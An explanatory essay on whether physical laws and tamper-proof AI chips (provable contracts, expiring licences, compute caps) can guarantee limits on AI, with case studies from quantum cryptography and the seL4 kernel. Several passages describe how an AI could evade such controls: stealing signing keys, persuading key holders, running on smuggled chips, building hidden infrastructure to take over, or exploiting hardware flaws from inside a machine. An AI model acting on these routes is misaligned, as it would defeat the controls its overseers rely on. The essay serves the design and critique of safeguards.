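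The energy argument doesn't apply to reversible computers in this case either, so a complete proof also needs a limit on speed. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter cannot perform more than about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, even if all its mass-energy is used for computation. At one guess per operation, a thousand tonnes of matter computing at this limit would still take about 3 × 10¹² years.

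The argument assumes that attackers can learn about the key only by guessing. They might instead read it from the computer's memory, trick its owner into revealing it, or discover that a faulty generator chose it from only a few thousand possibilities. A flaw in the cipher could also reduce the number of guesses needed.

Even for a perfect cipher, the energy argument depends on the kind of computer. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, would need only about 2¹²⁸ steps to find a 256-bit key. At one erased bit per step, that is 10¹⁸ joules, which a one-gigawatt power station delivers in about 30 years, so energy limits do not rule out the search. Engineers expect such keys to remain safe because the steps have to run largely one after another, which would take about 10²² years at a billion steps a second.

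### Better algorithms for the same budget

A limit on the number of operations stops working when someone finds a way to do the same task with fewer operations, and researchers keep finding such ways. Running a neural network consists mainly of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The method taught in schools takes about n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices reduces the count to about n^2.81.

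Decades of further work brought the exponent down to about 2.37. For n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, the school method takes 10¹² operations and a method with the lower exponent takes about 3 × 10⁹. The practical saving may be far smaller, because the exponent describes only how the count grows for very large matrices, and the constant factor may be enormous.

With a faster method, a cap of 10¹² operations may allow more work than its designer calculated. To rely on the cap, the designer would need a lower bound, a proof that no algorithm, known or unknown, can do the task in fewer than a given number of operations. Even a lower bound for exact matrix multiplication would not be enough, because an AI developer could use approximate multiplication or a network that needs fewer multiplications. Nobody has a lower bound for tasks such as planning a cyberattack, and it is unclear how to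 state one.

### What steering requires

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a limit on control in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000). They measured the disorder of a system by its entropy H, which for equally likely states is the number of yes/no questions needed to identify the actual state. A controller that acts without looking is called open-loop, like a lawn sprinkler on a timer. A feedback controller measures the system first. The theorem states that

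reduction in disorder with feedback ≤ largest open-loop reduction + information gathered

The proof takes three steps:

1. Suppose the controller gathers I bits of information about the state. The remaining uncertainty, for someone who knows the measurement, is H − I on average.
2. Once the measurement has settled which action to take, that action works like an open-loop one. It can remove no more disorder than the largest open-loop reduction, D.
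3. The uncertainty at the end is therefore at least H − I − D, even for someone who knows the measurement. Someone who doesn't know it can only be more uncertain, so the total reduction is at most I + D.

For example, a closed box holding two coins, each equally likely to show heads or tails, has two bits of disorder. A controller can only turn the coins over. Without looking, it can't reduce the disorder, because turning over a random coin leaves it random, so D is zero. If it looks at one coin and turns that coin over when it shows tails, it removes one bit of disorder. To ensure that both coins show heads, it must look at both. If its sensor reads a coin correctly only 89 per cent of the time, each look provides about half a bit of information and lets the controller remove at most that much disorder.

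The theorem could support a guarantee about a drone. Suppose random gusts add two bits of uncertainty about its position every second, and no fixed setting of the controls would reduce that uncertainty. The drone can hold its course only if its sensors provide at least two bits a second. If something blocks the sensors, the drone will drift, whatever software it runs.

But precise steering usually requires very little information. Dividing a city of 10 by 10 kilometres into 10-metre squares gives a million squares, and 20 bits are enough to pick out one of them. A channel of 10 kilobytes a second could supply those bits in 0.25 milliseconds. Information that the system already has also counts, so an AI trained on maps and timetables may need to observe very little. A designer who wanted to prevent precise steering by limiting the system's information would have to remove almost all of it.

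The theorem also doesn't measure whether the result is good. A controller that puts both coins tails-up removes as much disorder as one that puts both heads-up, so the theorem fails the same-values test just as energy does. Much harm also needs no feedback. If the controller has a move that sets both coins to tails whatever they showed before, D is two bits and the controller needs no information. Similarly, opening a dam gate empties the reservoir whatever the water level was. Destruction often increases disorder, and the theorem sets no upper limit on that increase.

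### A proof against runaway growth

Some people fear that an AI able to improve itself would become better at improving itself, and that its abilities would then grow faster and faster. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, look for measurable conditions that would rule this out, including limits on power and bandwidth. They write I for capability and suppose that it grows at the rate

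dI/dt = a × I^p

If p is greater than 1, capability reaches infinity in a finite time, which is called a singularity. If p is 1 or less and a stays bounded, it never does. For example, if a is 0.5 per year and capability starts at 1, it becomes infinite after two years when p = 2. When p = 1, it doubles about every 17 months and reaches 148 after ten years.

The mathematics is sound and well known, but it rules out less than it seems to. With p = 1 and a = 5, capability multiplies 22,000 times in two years, and the system still passes. Infinite capability was already physically impossible, because a machine with finite memory has a finite number of states, so any score that gives each state a finite value has a maximum. People worry about growth that is finite but too fast to control, and a safety specification would have to set a numerical limit on the growth rate.

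Jafari and colleagues measure capability on a scale that has a maximum. The score rises as a system's error rates fall towards a floor, the lowest error anyone could achieve. Suppose a system starts with a score of 0 when it gets 20 per cent of the questions on a test wrong, and the floor is 2 per cent. Halving the errors adds ln 2, or 0.69, and reaching the floor brings the score to ln 10, or 2.3. The score cannot exceed 2.3 unless errors fall below the floor. This definition rules out a singularity in which capability becomes infinite, even without limits on power. It does not rule out the paper's second kind of singularity, in which capability stays finite but its growth rate becomes infinite.

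Jafari and colleagues suggest estimating p from operating records, by plotting the logarithm of the growth rate against the logarithm of capability and measuring the slope. They wrongly conclude that rescaling the test results does not change the slope. Moving the zero of the scale does change it, and their method puts the zero at a reference date that the user picks. Suppose capability grows at the rate I², so that p is 2, and has reached 10. If someone moves the zero up by 9, the same system scores 1 and the measured slope is 0.2, which looks very safe even though capability on the original scale will be infinite after a tenth of a unit of time.

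A power cap alone does not guarantee a limit on growth. In the paper's model, growth depends on computing power, data and the efficiency of the algorithms, and efficiency may itself rise with capability. A power cap limits computing power, but if efficiency contributes in proportion to the square of capability, growth runs away even at constant power. Ruling this out requires showing that better algorithms arrive slowly enough, which is a claim about future discoveries, not a law of physics. The model also assumes that growth changes smoothly. Discovering a much better algorithm would cause a sudden jump, and a slope measured beforehand might no longer apply. Jafari and colleagues leave such discontinuities to future work.

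A cap on one facility's power limits the computing done there, but a system that earns money or gains access to other data centres can grow elsewhere. The paper's equations include reinvested profits, which can cause runaway growth once returns increase faster than the capital invested. Jafari and colleagues also recommend caps on power and data flow that act automatically when growth exceeds a threshold. These would limit what the capped machines can do without anyone having to estimate p, provided the machines or their chips enforce the caps.

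## Building a limit into hardware

A microwave oven does not heat anything while its door is open, because the manufacturer has run its power through a switch that only a closed door can press. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal for hardware similarly enforces a rule that physics does not impose. It makes the machine depend on something, such as power or a secret key, that it gets only when someone has followed the rule. AI chips are a natural place to try this, because training a leading model takes tens of thousands of them.

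### How a chip could check a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro call such a rule a provable contract. They generalised it from smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that pay automatically once certain conditions hold. In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro describes a provable contract as a gatekeeper between an AI and whatever the AI acts on. The gatekeeper carries out an action if and only if the proof passes.

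Suppose the rule for an AI chip is that no program may write to the memory that holds the chip's activity log. Running a program would then take four steps:

1. The data centre's software sends the program to the chip, together with a proof that the program never writes to the log.
2. A small separate processor, the checker, goes through the proof line by line. The main chip has no wiring that could change the rule or the checker's own program.
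3. If every line follows, the checker loads that exact program into the main chip and releases the key that decrypts the AI model's weights.
4. If any line fails, the checker releases nothing. The weights stay encrypted, and without the key they are as useless as random numbers.

The rule about the log has nothing to do with physics, but bypassing it now requires finding a 256-bit key, which is far too long to guess. In a machine with a motor, the checker could close a switch to power the motor instead of releasing a key.

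The checker needn't slow the chip down much, because it can keep a record of the programs that have passed and check each one only once.

Some rules can't be checked with a proof. For example, a regulator may want a chip to run only for companies that have passed an audit, and no theorem about a program can show that a company passed one. The checker can instead require a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a private key can compute but anyone can verify with the matching public key. The signature shows who approved the program, but the regulator still has to rely on the key holders to approve programs wisely.

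### A gatekeeper in a sealed case

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed design for such a chip. ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research, commissioned the work, and co-author David Dalrymple came up with the original concept. The design puts the AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof case with a "guarantee processor", which does the checker's job. This processor sits between the chip and the outside world, so it can inspect, encrypt or block any data going in or out.

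A companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), compares places to put the processor. The most promising one for outside developers is the network card that connects a chip to other servers. These cards already contain programmable processors, and a data centre can replace them without redesigning the chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on the fast links between Nvidia's H100 chips would use about 3 per cent of the chips' computing power.

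The case has to detect any attempt to break in. In one design, a thin conductor winds back and forth through the walls, and a circuit constantly measures the conductor's capacitance (how much charge it holds at a given voltage). If a drill cuts or displaces the conductor, the reading changes and the circuit erases the chip's private key within milliseconds. A battery keeps the circuit running if someone disconnects the power.

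The chip needs this key to read its stored data and to prove its identity to other chips, so a thief who opens the case gets neither the weights nor a chip that the others will accept. But the silicon still works, and the thief might use it to run some other model without any rules. Petrie and Aarne therefore list ways to destroy the chip as well:

- Capacitors could discharge through the chip and burn out its circuits. Manufacturers could add these to existing designs.
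- Thousands of tiny "antifuses" could make permanent connections in the wrong places. These have to be part of the chip from the start.
- Nanothermite, a material that burns fast and very hot, could melt critical parts. This option is the most experimental.

Tegmark and Omohundro warn that an attacker could trigger self-destruction to disable machines. Petrie and colleagues would keep the trigger separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can reach it remotely. False alarms would also be expensive. If one chip in a thousand had a false alarm each year, a data centre with 100,000 chips would lose 100 of them. The case also has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip, which may require openings for air or coolant that an attacker could exploit.

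Seals and cameras are a cheaper alternative. They show inspectors that someone has opened a case but don't stop the chip from running afterwards. That may be enough to expose a company that wants to keep its cheating secret, but it would not stop a government that no longer cares about being caught.

### Permission that runs out

A regulator might want to switch off a chip that is already running. Petrie and colleagues argue that the only reliable method is to make the chip need a fresh licence every so often and stop without one. The chip's owner controls its cables and could block a stop command, but blocking the regulator's licences would only make the chip stop sooner.

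The licence is a short signed message that permits, for instance, a particular chip to run until 1 March. The signature protects the message from tampering, so it can travel by any route, including on a memory stick to a chip with no network connection. The guarantee processor compares the date with its own secure clock. A simpler design counts the chip's operating cycles instead of checking the date, but an owner could then save a licence for later by leaving the chip switched off.

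Short licences give the regulator more control. If licences last 90 days, a company that breaks the rules on the first day can keep computing for nearly three months. Daily licences would cut this to a day, but one missed delivery could halt a whole data centre. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest a steady supply of digital tokens that expire quickly. They compare this to breeding dangerous bacteria to need a rare chemical, so that the bacteria die if they escape from the laboratory.

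Whoever signs the licences has great power over everyone who owns a chip. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring signatures from several governments, or guaranteeing that small-scale computing will always work without a licence. The drawback of the second option is that if the permanent permission contains a loophole, nobody can force owners to install a fix.

A chip could also stop working outside permitted places. Tegmark and Omohundro propose putting a GPS receiver in the device, but GPS signals are faint and a nearby transmitter can imitate them. Petrie and colleagues propose that the chip exchange signed messages with trusted computers at known locations. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that whatever holds the chip's key is within 1,500 kilometres. Whoever runs the trusted computers could disable a chip by ignoring its messages, so here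 too Petrie and colleagues suggest relying on more than one government.

### Rules about what the chip computes

The guarantee processor could also limit how much computation goes into training a model. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, a data centre with 100,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach it in about 12 days. Each chip would have done only 10²¹ operations by then, so it could not detect the breach from its own count. In the proposed design, each guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt to its results, recording how many operations went into them. The next processor adds its own operations to the total, and when the total reaches the limit, the processors block further training. The developer can show outsiders a signed statement that the total is below the limit without revealing the exact figure or anything else about the model.

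Other rules could require a developer to test a model at regular intervals and halt training if it gets a dangerous score. The processors could also encrypt any weights they release so that only approved chips can read them. This would be a stronger defence against theft than a bandwidth cap, because thieves who copied the whole file would still need a key to use it.

A developer might try to evade the limit by training ten models just below it and combining them. Petrie and colleagues expect the combined system to be weaker than a single large model, and suggest setting the limit lower to allow for this tactic. A limit on operations also becomes less effective as algorithms improve.

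The most important restriction is that the processor can enforce only distinctions that appear in the computation. Someone who uses an AI to find security flaws in a program may want to repair them or exploit them, and the chip may do exactly the same work in both cases. The cable that carried OPEN and SHUT to the dam had the same limitation.

This is one reason the 2025 report is more modest than Dalrymple's original idea. Dalrymple imagined a chip with no software bugs and an impenetrable case, which would enforce an agreed set of rules without reporting to anyone. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, concluded that key parts of this were probably infeasible, at least at first. They expect early versions to need occasional physical inspections, and therefore a register of who owns the chips and where they are.

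### Cost and progress by late 2026

Petrie and Aarne estimate that a working version would cost $10 million to $100 million to develop. Their estimates for the separate parts add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years of work. If the parts fit easily into existing equipment, deployment could begin within two to four years. Otherwise chip makers would have to build the system into new designs, which might take one to four years, and older chips would remain useful for advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after that. If manufacturers had started in April 2025, when the report came out, the new chips would have displaced the old ones sometime from about the end of 2028 to early 2033. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027.

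Some of the components already exist. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that monitors a chip's power use. Nvidia sells chips that can keep data encrypted and sign statements about the software they run, but as of April 2025 it did not claim that these features would withstand sophisticated physical tampering. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, has worked with the company Mithril Security on a demonstration in which the owner of a confidential model leases it to an untrusted customer. In an article for IFP, a think tank in Washington, Ammann and Dalrymple called for a publicly backed research programme to develop the rest.

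Legislators have concentrated on location. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 were smuggled there in 2024 and 2025. The proposed Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" to detect such diversion. An industry association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026), Nvidia's representatives told Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, that the company could do the tracking. Foster said that they never put this in writing.

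The bill would require much less than provably compliant hardware. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which would count periodic visits by inspectors as a security mechanism. Rehman objects that owners could move chips before a visit they knew was coming. Even a location signal would only alert the authorities that a chip had gone missing, and the quoted passage does not require the chip to stop working.

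In November, Newsroom America described the act as one of three chip bills that might go into the annual defence bill. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three chip-export bills to it, as Faisal reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The defence bill had not yet become law, though Congress has passed one every year for more than 50 years.

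### How far the comparison with physical law goes

Tegmark and Omohundro compare compliant hardware to immutable laws of physics, and the comparison is fair for a program running on the chip. If no sequence of instructions can change the rule, no program can change it, however intelligent it is. The proof covers every program at once, as the energy limit on the warehouse robot did.

The comparison assumes that the chip behaves as designed. The rowhammer attack violates that assumption, and Omohundro notes that Nvidia's chips are vulnerable to it. Omohundro proposes also requiring a proof that the program never uses memory in a pattern that could trigger the attack.

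Unlike a law of nature, a flexible guarantee is also meant to be changeable by people. An AI that stole enough signing keys, or persuaded enough of the people who hold them, could get the rule changed without breaking into the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro propose "provable meta-contracts", which set the procedure for changing other contracts, such as a vote. These could ensure that the vote follows the procedure, but not that the voters resist persuasion.

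Tegmark and Omohundro also point out that if our universe were a computer simulation, we still could not travel faster than light inside it. But whoever owned the computer could rewrite the program or switch it off. An AI chip also has people outside it, including its owner, repair staff and thieves, and the AI may be able to message or pay them.

Those people can get around the rule in ways that nobody can get around a physical law. They can alter the chip, and Petrie and Aarne think that attackers working for a national government could probably defeat the best protective cases now available. Anyone who copies the private key out of one chip can make unprotected machines pass for it. People can also use a different chip, because the rule, unlike conservation of energy, applies only to chips built to enforce it.

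The hardware can support a conditional guarantee that no program will make the chip break its rule as long as the case is intact, the keys are secret and the chip matches its design. That would still be valuable, since it would hold for programs that nobody understands. Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that breaking the contract is "provably physically impossible" is true only under those conditions.

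### AI on other hardware

In the 2024 online discussion of Dickson's article, a commenter objected that an AI could avoid the protected machines. An AI that wanted to take over might build its own infrastructure underground or on another planet, starting with a few robots and factories that could copy themselves. Protecting existing infrastructure would therefore be a partial solution at best.

An AI wouldn't need to go that far, because ordinary chips are already widespread. Petrie and colleagues accept that some computing power will always remain outside their system, and they expect the system to control only the most computationally demanding AI. That would still cover the training of leading models, which takes so many chips and so much electricity that it is hard to hide. Running a finished model takes far less of both. If thieves could compress a terabyte of weights by a factor of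 16, they would fit in the 80 gigabytes of memory on a single H100 chip.

One defence is to encrypt powerful models' weights from the start of training, to keep the models off unprotected chips. This works only if everyone able to train such models uses the protected chips. Petrie and colleagues point out that a country that makes its own chips could resume making ordinary ones.

In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro also proposes protecting the machines that an AI acts through, arguing that harm usually comes from what a model does in the world, not from running it. Drones could refuse control by an AI that has no verified record of its origin, and websites could reject its programs and posts. An AI on a smuggled chip could still run but would have fewer ways to act. This helps against an AI that depends on other people's equipment, but does little against one that can find older machines without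 the checks or build its own.

Omohundro agreed with the commenter that a hidden AI could be a huge problem. Omohundro's designs for a safe world require every AI to operate within a single proven infrastructure, and the risk would be highest before that infrastructure exists. Omohundro suggested that provable hardware might help find hidden AIs in the meantime. Countries could accept networks of sensors on their territory if each sensor came with a proof that it would transmit only if it detected a specified situation, such as an undeclared data centre in a desert. That might make a treaty easier to accept, but someone would still have to put the sensors in the right places, and Omohundro admitted not yet understanding how such arrangements would play out.

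## Checking the device against the assumptions of the proof

If a guarantee depends on a chip matching its design, it is useful only if someone can verify that the chip matches. Cryptographers and operating-system designers have been building proven designs into real equipment for decades, and they have learned a lot about how equipment can fail to match its design. The longest-running attempt to get security from a law of physics is quantum key distribution (QKD).

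### Why reading a photon disturbs it

QKD lets two people, conventionally called Alice and Bob, build up a shared secret key by sending single photons (particles of light) through an optical fibre. Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard published the first protocol in 1984:

1. Alice encodes each random bit in a photon's polarisation, the direction in which its light vibrates. She chooses at random between two alphabets. In the upright alphabet, horizontal means 0 and vertical means 1. The diagonal alphabet uses the two slanting directions.
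2. Bob also chooses an alphabet at random for each photon. If he chooses the same one as Alice, he reads her bit. If he chooses the other, his result is random.
3. Alice and Bob announce their alphabets, but not their bits, and keep only the bits for which the alphabets agree.
4. An eavesdropper, Eve, who measures a photon on its way must also choose an alphabet. Half the time she chooses the wrong one, and her measurement leaves the photon polarised in her alphabet instead of Alice's. Bob then gets the wrong bit half the time.

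Eve therefore causes errors in about a quarter of the bits that Alice and Bob keep. If they compare 100 of those bits, the chance of finding no errors is 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about one in three trillion. Eve can't avoid detection by copying the photons first. The equations of quantum mechanics are linear, so a machine that copies every horizontal and vertical photon correctly must copy diagonal ones incorrectly.

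Real fibres cause some errors too. Alice and Bob assume that Eve caused all of them, calculate the most she could have learned, and shorten the key enough to make her knowledge useless. If there are too many errors, they give up. In 1996 Dominic Mayers published a proof that this works against any measurement quantum mechanics allows, however much computing power Eve has.

Under this law, a set of photons that someone has read gives different results, on average, from a set that nobody has touched, so measurements can distinguish the two. Conservation of energy could not distinguish the commands OPEN and SHUT at the dam, because their totals were the same.

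### Detectors that differed from the proof

The proof assumes that Alice's and Bob's equipment behaves as the protocol describes. *Hacking commercial quantum cryptography systems by tailored bright illumination* (Lydersen, Wiechers and colleagues, 2010) tested that assumption on two commercial systems, from ID Quantique and MagiQ Technologies. The proof treats Bob's detectors as responding to single photons, but the real detectors did so only under certain conditions. Eve could have changed those conditions, controlled what the detectors registered, and obtained the whole key without leaving a trace.

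Quantum mechanics held throughout and the theorem was still valid, but it didn't apply to those detectors. ID Quantique added countermeasures, while MagiQ said it had discontinued the model. Lydersen and colleagues suggested a meter to monitor the light entering Bob's equipment, but thought the security proof would have to account for its readings as well. They did not yet know how to design a detector that nobody could hack.

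*Measurement device independent quantum key distribution* (Lo, Curty and Qi, 2011) removed the assumption about detectors. Alice and Bob both send photons to a station between them, which announces only how their bits are related, for example that they differ. The announcement doesn't reveal which of them has the 1, so the key can stay secret even if Eve owns the station and all its detectors. The proof therefore covers every detector flaw, including those nobody has discovered, but it still needs an accurate description of the light sources.

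Sources can leak information too. In *Electromagnetic Side-Channel Vulnerability in QKD Equipment*, Fujiwara, Fujii and colleagues (2026) measured the radio waves from a prototype transmitter and found that they varied with the quantum state it was producing. An eavesdropper might therefore learn a bit from the radio waves without touching the photon. Better shielding and design can reduce the leak. In *Deterministic QKD source robust against side-channel attacks*, Tamaki, Curty and colleagues (2026) propose a source designed to leak less. They point out that ignoring leaks from the source compromises security, while allowing for them in the proof reduces performance.

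### Security without a description of the equipment

Device-independent QKD drops most assumptions about the equipment. It treats Alice's and Bob's apparatus as two closed boxes and tests them with a game. Each box receives a random bit and outputs a bit, without access to the other box's input. The boxes win if their outputs match, except when both inputs are 1, in which case the outputs must differ.

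Boxes that carry a list of prepared answers can win at most 75 per cent of the time. They can win every time at least one question is 0 only if all four answers on the list are the same, and then they lose when both questions are 1. But if the boxes share entangled particles, whose measurement results are correlated more strongly than any such list allows, they can win up to 85.4 per cent of the time. This is a version of a theorem John Bell published in 1964.

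If Eve knew every answer in advance, she would have a list of prepared answers, and no such list can win more than 75 per cent of the time. A higher win rate therefore limits what she can know, and the limit tightens as the rate approaches 85.4 per cent. Users can measure the win rate without looking inside the boxes. If a component drifts out of calibration, the win rate falls and the protocol stops instead of producing an unsafe key.

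Four assumptions remain, according to Nadlinger, Drmota and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental quantum key distribution certified by Bell's theorem*:

- Quantum theory is correct.
- Alice and Bob can stop information from leaking out of their laboratories.
- They can choose the questions privately and at random.
- The ordinary computers that process the results are trustworthy.

The review *Quantum Key Distribution with Imperfections* (2026) adds that quantum theory must be complete, which is a smaller version of the dispute over how much physics is settled. Nadlinger and colleagues consider isolation the most critical assumption in practice. A box with a hidden transmitter could win the game and still send Eve the key. Placing the laboratories far apart doesn't solve this, because a leaked result is just as damaging if it reaches Eve a second later.

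*Nature* published two experiments of this kind in 2022. At Oxford, Nadlinger and colleagues used two strontium ions about 2 metres apart. Before measuring each ion, they moved it away from the optical link to keep the settings and results from leaking. The run produced enough bits for more than 370 keys of 256 bits each. Alice and Bob had to share about 1.2 million secret bits beforehand, but they used up only 256 and could reuse the rest.

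*Experimental device-independent quantum key distribution between distant users* (Zhang, van Leent and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in Munich that used two rubidium atoms 400 metres apart. The team estimated how much key an unlimited run would yield, but did not have time to generate a key. According to the review *The future of secure communications* (2025), only the Oxford team, of the two, had completed the whole protocol as of April 2025.

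Later experiments cover much longer distances. *Device-independent quantum key distribution over 100 km with single atoms* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a run over 11 kilometres of fibre that produced an average of 0.06 secret bits a second, so a 256-bit key would take more than an hour. The 100 kilometres in the title refers to a rate calculated for an unlimited amount of data. All the equipment was in one laboratory. In *An asymmetric atom-photon architecture for device-independent quantum key distribution over 25 km*, Meiers, Haen and colleagues (2026) replaced one of the atoms with a simpler photon detector. They explicitly do not claim device-independent security, because they used the same data to tune the analysis and evaluate the result.

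| Experiment | Distance | Duration | Key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2022 | 2 metres | about 8 hours | 95,628 bits |
| Munich, 2022 | 400 metres | 75 hours | none completed; estimated 0.07 bits per entangled pair |
| Hefei, 2026 | 11 kilometres of fibre | 624 hours | estimated 135,300 bits |
| Saarbrücken, 2026 | 25 kilometres of fibre | about 4 days of measurement | estimated 69 bits |

*Prepare-and-measure quantum key distribution from a bound on information leakage* (2026) proposes a compromise between describing the whole device and describing almost none of it. The proof assumes a single numerical limit on the information that leaves Alice's source, and needs no model of Bob's detectors. An inspector would still need evidence that the source stays within this limit, but would know what to measure.

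### What security agencies recommend

The US National Security Agency (NSA) first published guidance on QKD in October 2020 and has not changed its position since. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cybersecurity Resources* describes the security of QKD as "highly implementation-dependent rather than assured by laws of physics". The agency also objects that the hardware is expensive and hard to patch, and that long routes often need relay stations whose staff must be trustworthy. Eve can also block communication by disturbing the line. Alice cannot verify through QKD alone that she is talking to Bob, so she also needs some other form of cryptography.

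NSA also notes that cryptography tolerates far less error than most physical engineering. In the Oxford experiment, for example, the proof allowed a one-in-ten-billion chance of an insecure key. If the laboratory has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking, a leak is ten million times more likely than the failure the proof allows for, so a better proof would hardly improve the guarantee. A system can also get worse after inspectors have approved it, a concern that the agency added in its October 2026 statement, according to Ivezic (2026) in *NSA Still Says No to QKD, With a New Certification Case*.

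European agencies take a similar view. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden concluded in a joint *Position Paper on Quantum Key Distribution* (January 2024) that QKD was practical only in some niche cases. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says in *Quantum networking technologies* (2025) that it will not support QKD for government or military use. It accepts that QKD's security can be proved, but only "given a model of operation".

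These agencies recommend post-quantum cryptography, which is software based on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, even with a quantum computer, though nobody has proved that the problems are hard. The agencies prefer this unproved assumption, which anyone can test, to a theorem about equipment that few people can check. The assumption could still fail, and *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA wants operators to be able to change algorithms easily.

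Supporters of QKD regard its problems as temporary. Technopolis' *Quantum key distribution research report* (2026), commissioned by the British government, draws on 38 interviews, about a quarter of them with suppliers of QKD equipment. The interviewees accepted that real systems depart from the proof, but didn't consider this a fundamental flaw. All the uses Technopolis identified were research, testbeds or pilots. It recommended funding for standards, tests and certification, which are ways to check the device rather than the theorem.

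### The seL4 kernel and the processor it runs on

Proofs about software also depend on a device, but they have a better record. seL4 is a kernel, the core of an operating system, and it controls each program's access to the computer's memory and other resources. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues at NICTA, an Australian research centre, proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code conform to a formal specification. The proof took about 20 person-years and exposed 144 defects in the code, compared with 16 found by earlier testing.

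Later proofs covered the compiled machine code, so users need not trust the compiler, and showed that a correctly configured kernel stops programs from changing or reading one another's data without permission. All of these proofs assume that the processor works as its manual describes and that memory keeps what programs store in it. The original proof also assumed that some hand-written assembly and start-up code was correct, and that devices able to write directly to memory were switched off or worked correctly.

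DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested seL4 on vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012. One was Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. At the start, a team of professional hackers could take it over easily. Engineers then rebuilt its software, using seL4 to separate the flight controls from less important functions. In 2015 the hackers had six weeks to attack it, starting with control of the part of the software that ran the camera, but they could not break out of that part or disrupt the flight.

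That is good evidence that the kernel's separation works on real hardware against skilled people who attack through software. But the hackers did not try to tamper with the chips, so the trial provides little evidence that the separation would hold against an adversary who does.

Software alone can violate some assumptions about hardware by exploiting flaws in memory and processors. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel tested 129 memory modules for rowhammer, in which repeatedly accessing one row of memory corrupts data in nearby rows, and found errors in 110. On a vulnerable module, a program can obey every rule the kernel enforces and still change another program's data.

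Manufacturers added protection to newer memory, but researchers kept finding chips that it did not adequately protect. In September 2025 a team from ETH Zurich and Google reported that it had tested 15 modern DDR5 modules from one manufacturer and found all of them vulnerable. That summer, researchers at the University of Toronto had found the same kind of fault on an Nvidia graphics card, where changing a single bit could reduce an AI model's accuracy from 80 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Nvidia advised customers to turn on error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits to repair small errors. The Toronto researchers found that this could slow AI models by up to 10 per cent.

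The Spectre and Meltdown flaws, disclosed in January 2018, violated a different assumption. Processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and starting them early, then discarding the results if the guess is wrong. Designers had treated discarded work as if it had never happened, but it can affect how long later operations take, which can reveal secret data. seL4's proof of confidentiality did not cover timing, so it remained valid but guaranteed less than a user might have supposed.

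The seL4 developers added a defence against Meltdown for the affected Intel processors. Gernot Heiser and colleagues later developed "time protection", which clears the traces that one program leaves in the processor before another runs. They found that common processors had no way to clear all of these traces. A complete repair therefore requires new hardware, and researchers have built an open processor design with an instruction that clears them.

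### When someone can touch the server

Cloud companies rent out server processors with protected areas, which are supposed to keep a customer's data secret even from the company that owns the machine. Intel calls its versions SGX and TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts the data before sending it to memory and signs a statement about which software is running. The customer has to assume that the private key for these signatures never leaves the processor.

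In autumn 2025, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail showed that someone with physical access to the server could defeat these protections with equipment costing between about $50 and $1,000. In some of the attacks, the researchers recovered the signing keys, so they could have signed false statements about what a machine was running. TEE.fail also undermined the signed statements that Nvidia's AI chips use to show they are running in a protected environment.

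Intel and AMD responded that their products were not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it planned no fix. Nvidia said that physical controls reduce the risk. Relying on such controls may be reasonable for a bank that trusts its cloud provider's guards, but it helps much less with provably compliant hardware, whose owner may be the adversary.

The weakness resulted partly from a deliberate trade-off. Intel's earlier version of SGX also checked that nobody had altered or replaced the encrypted data in memory, but it could protect a few hundred megabytes at most. The server version protects up to 512 gigabytes per processor. To make this practical, Intel dropped the full check, so customers had to assume that nobody had tampered with the data.

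### A checklist for device assumptions

In each of these cases, the proof depended on a statement about the equipment that somebody could have written down and tested. Someone judging a guarantee can ask for a list of those statements and put the same questions to each:

| The proof assumes that | Who could violate this | What to measure first | What to monitor in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors respond only as the proof describes | Anyone with access to the fibre | Responses well outside normal operating conditions | Light entering the receiver |
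| The transmitter leaks no information about the key | Anyone close enough to pick up its emissions | Emissions for each signal it can send | Shielding, with repeat measurements |
| Memory changes only when a program writes to it | Any program on the machine | Disturbance errors in samples of each chip model | Memory activity and corrected errors |
| One program's timing reveals nothing about another's data | Any program that shares the processor | Timing differences when the secret data changes | Processor settings and updates |
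| Nobody touches the connection between processor and memory | The owner, staff or a thief | Hardware, before installation | Seals, cameras and tamper sensors |

Whether a guarantee is useful often depends on the second column. An assumption that only a visitor with tools can violate may be acceptable in a guarded building. But if any program can violate an assumption, so can an AI confined to the machine, and guarding the building won't prevent it.

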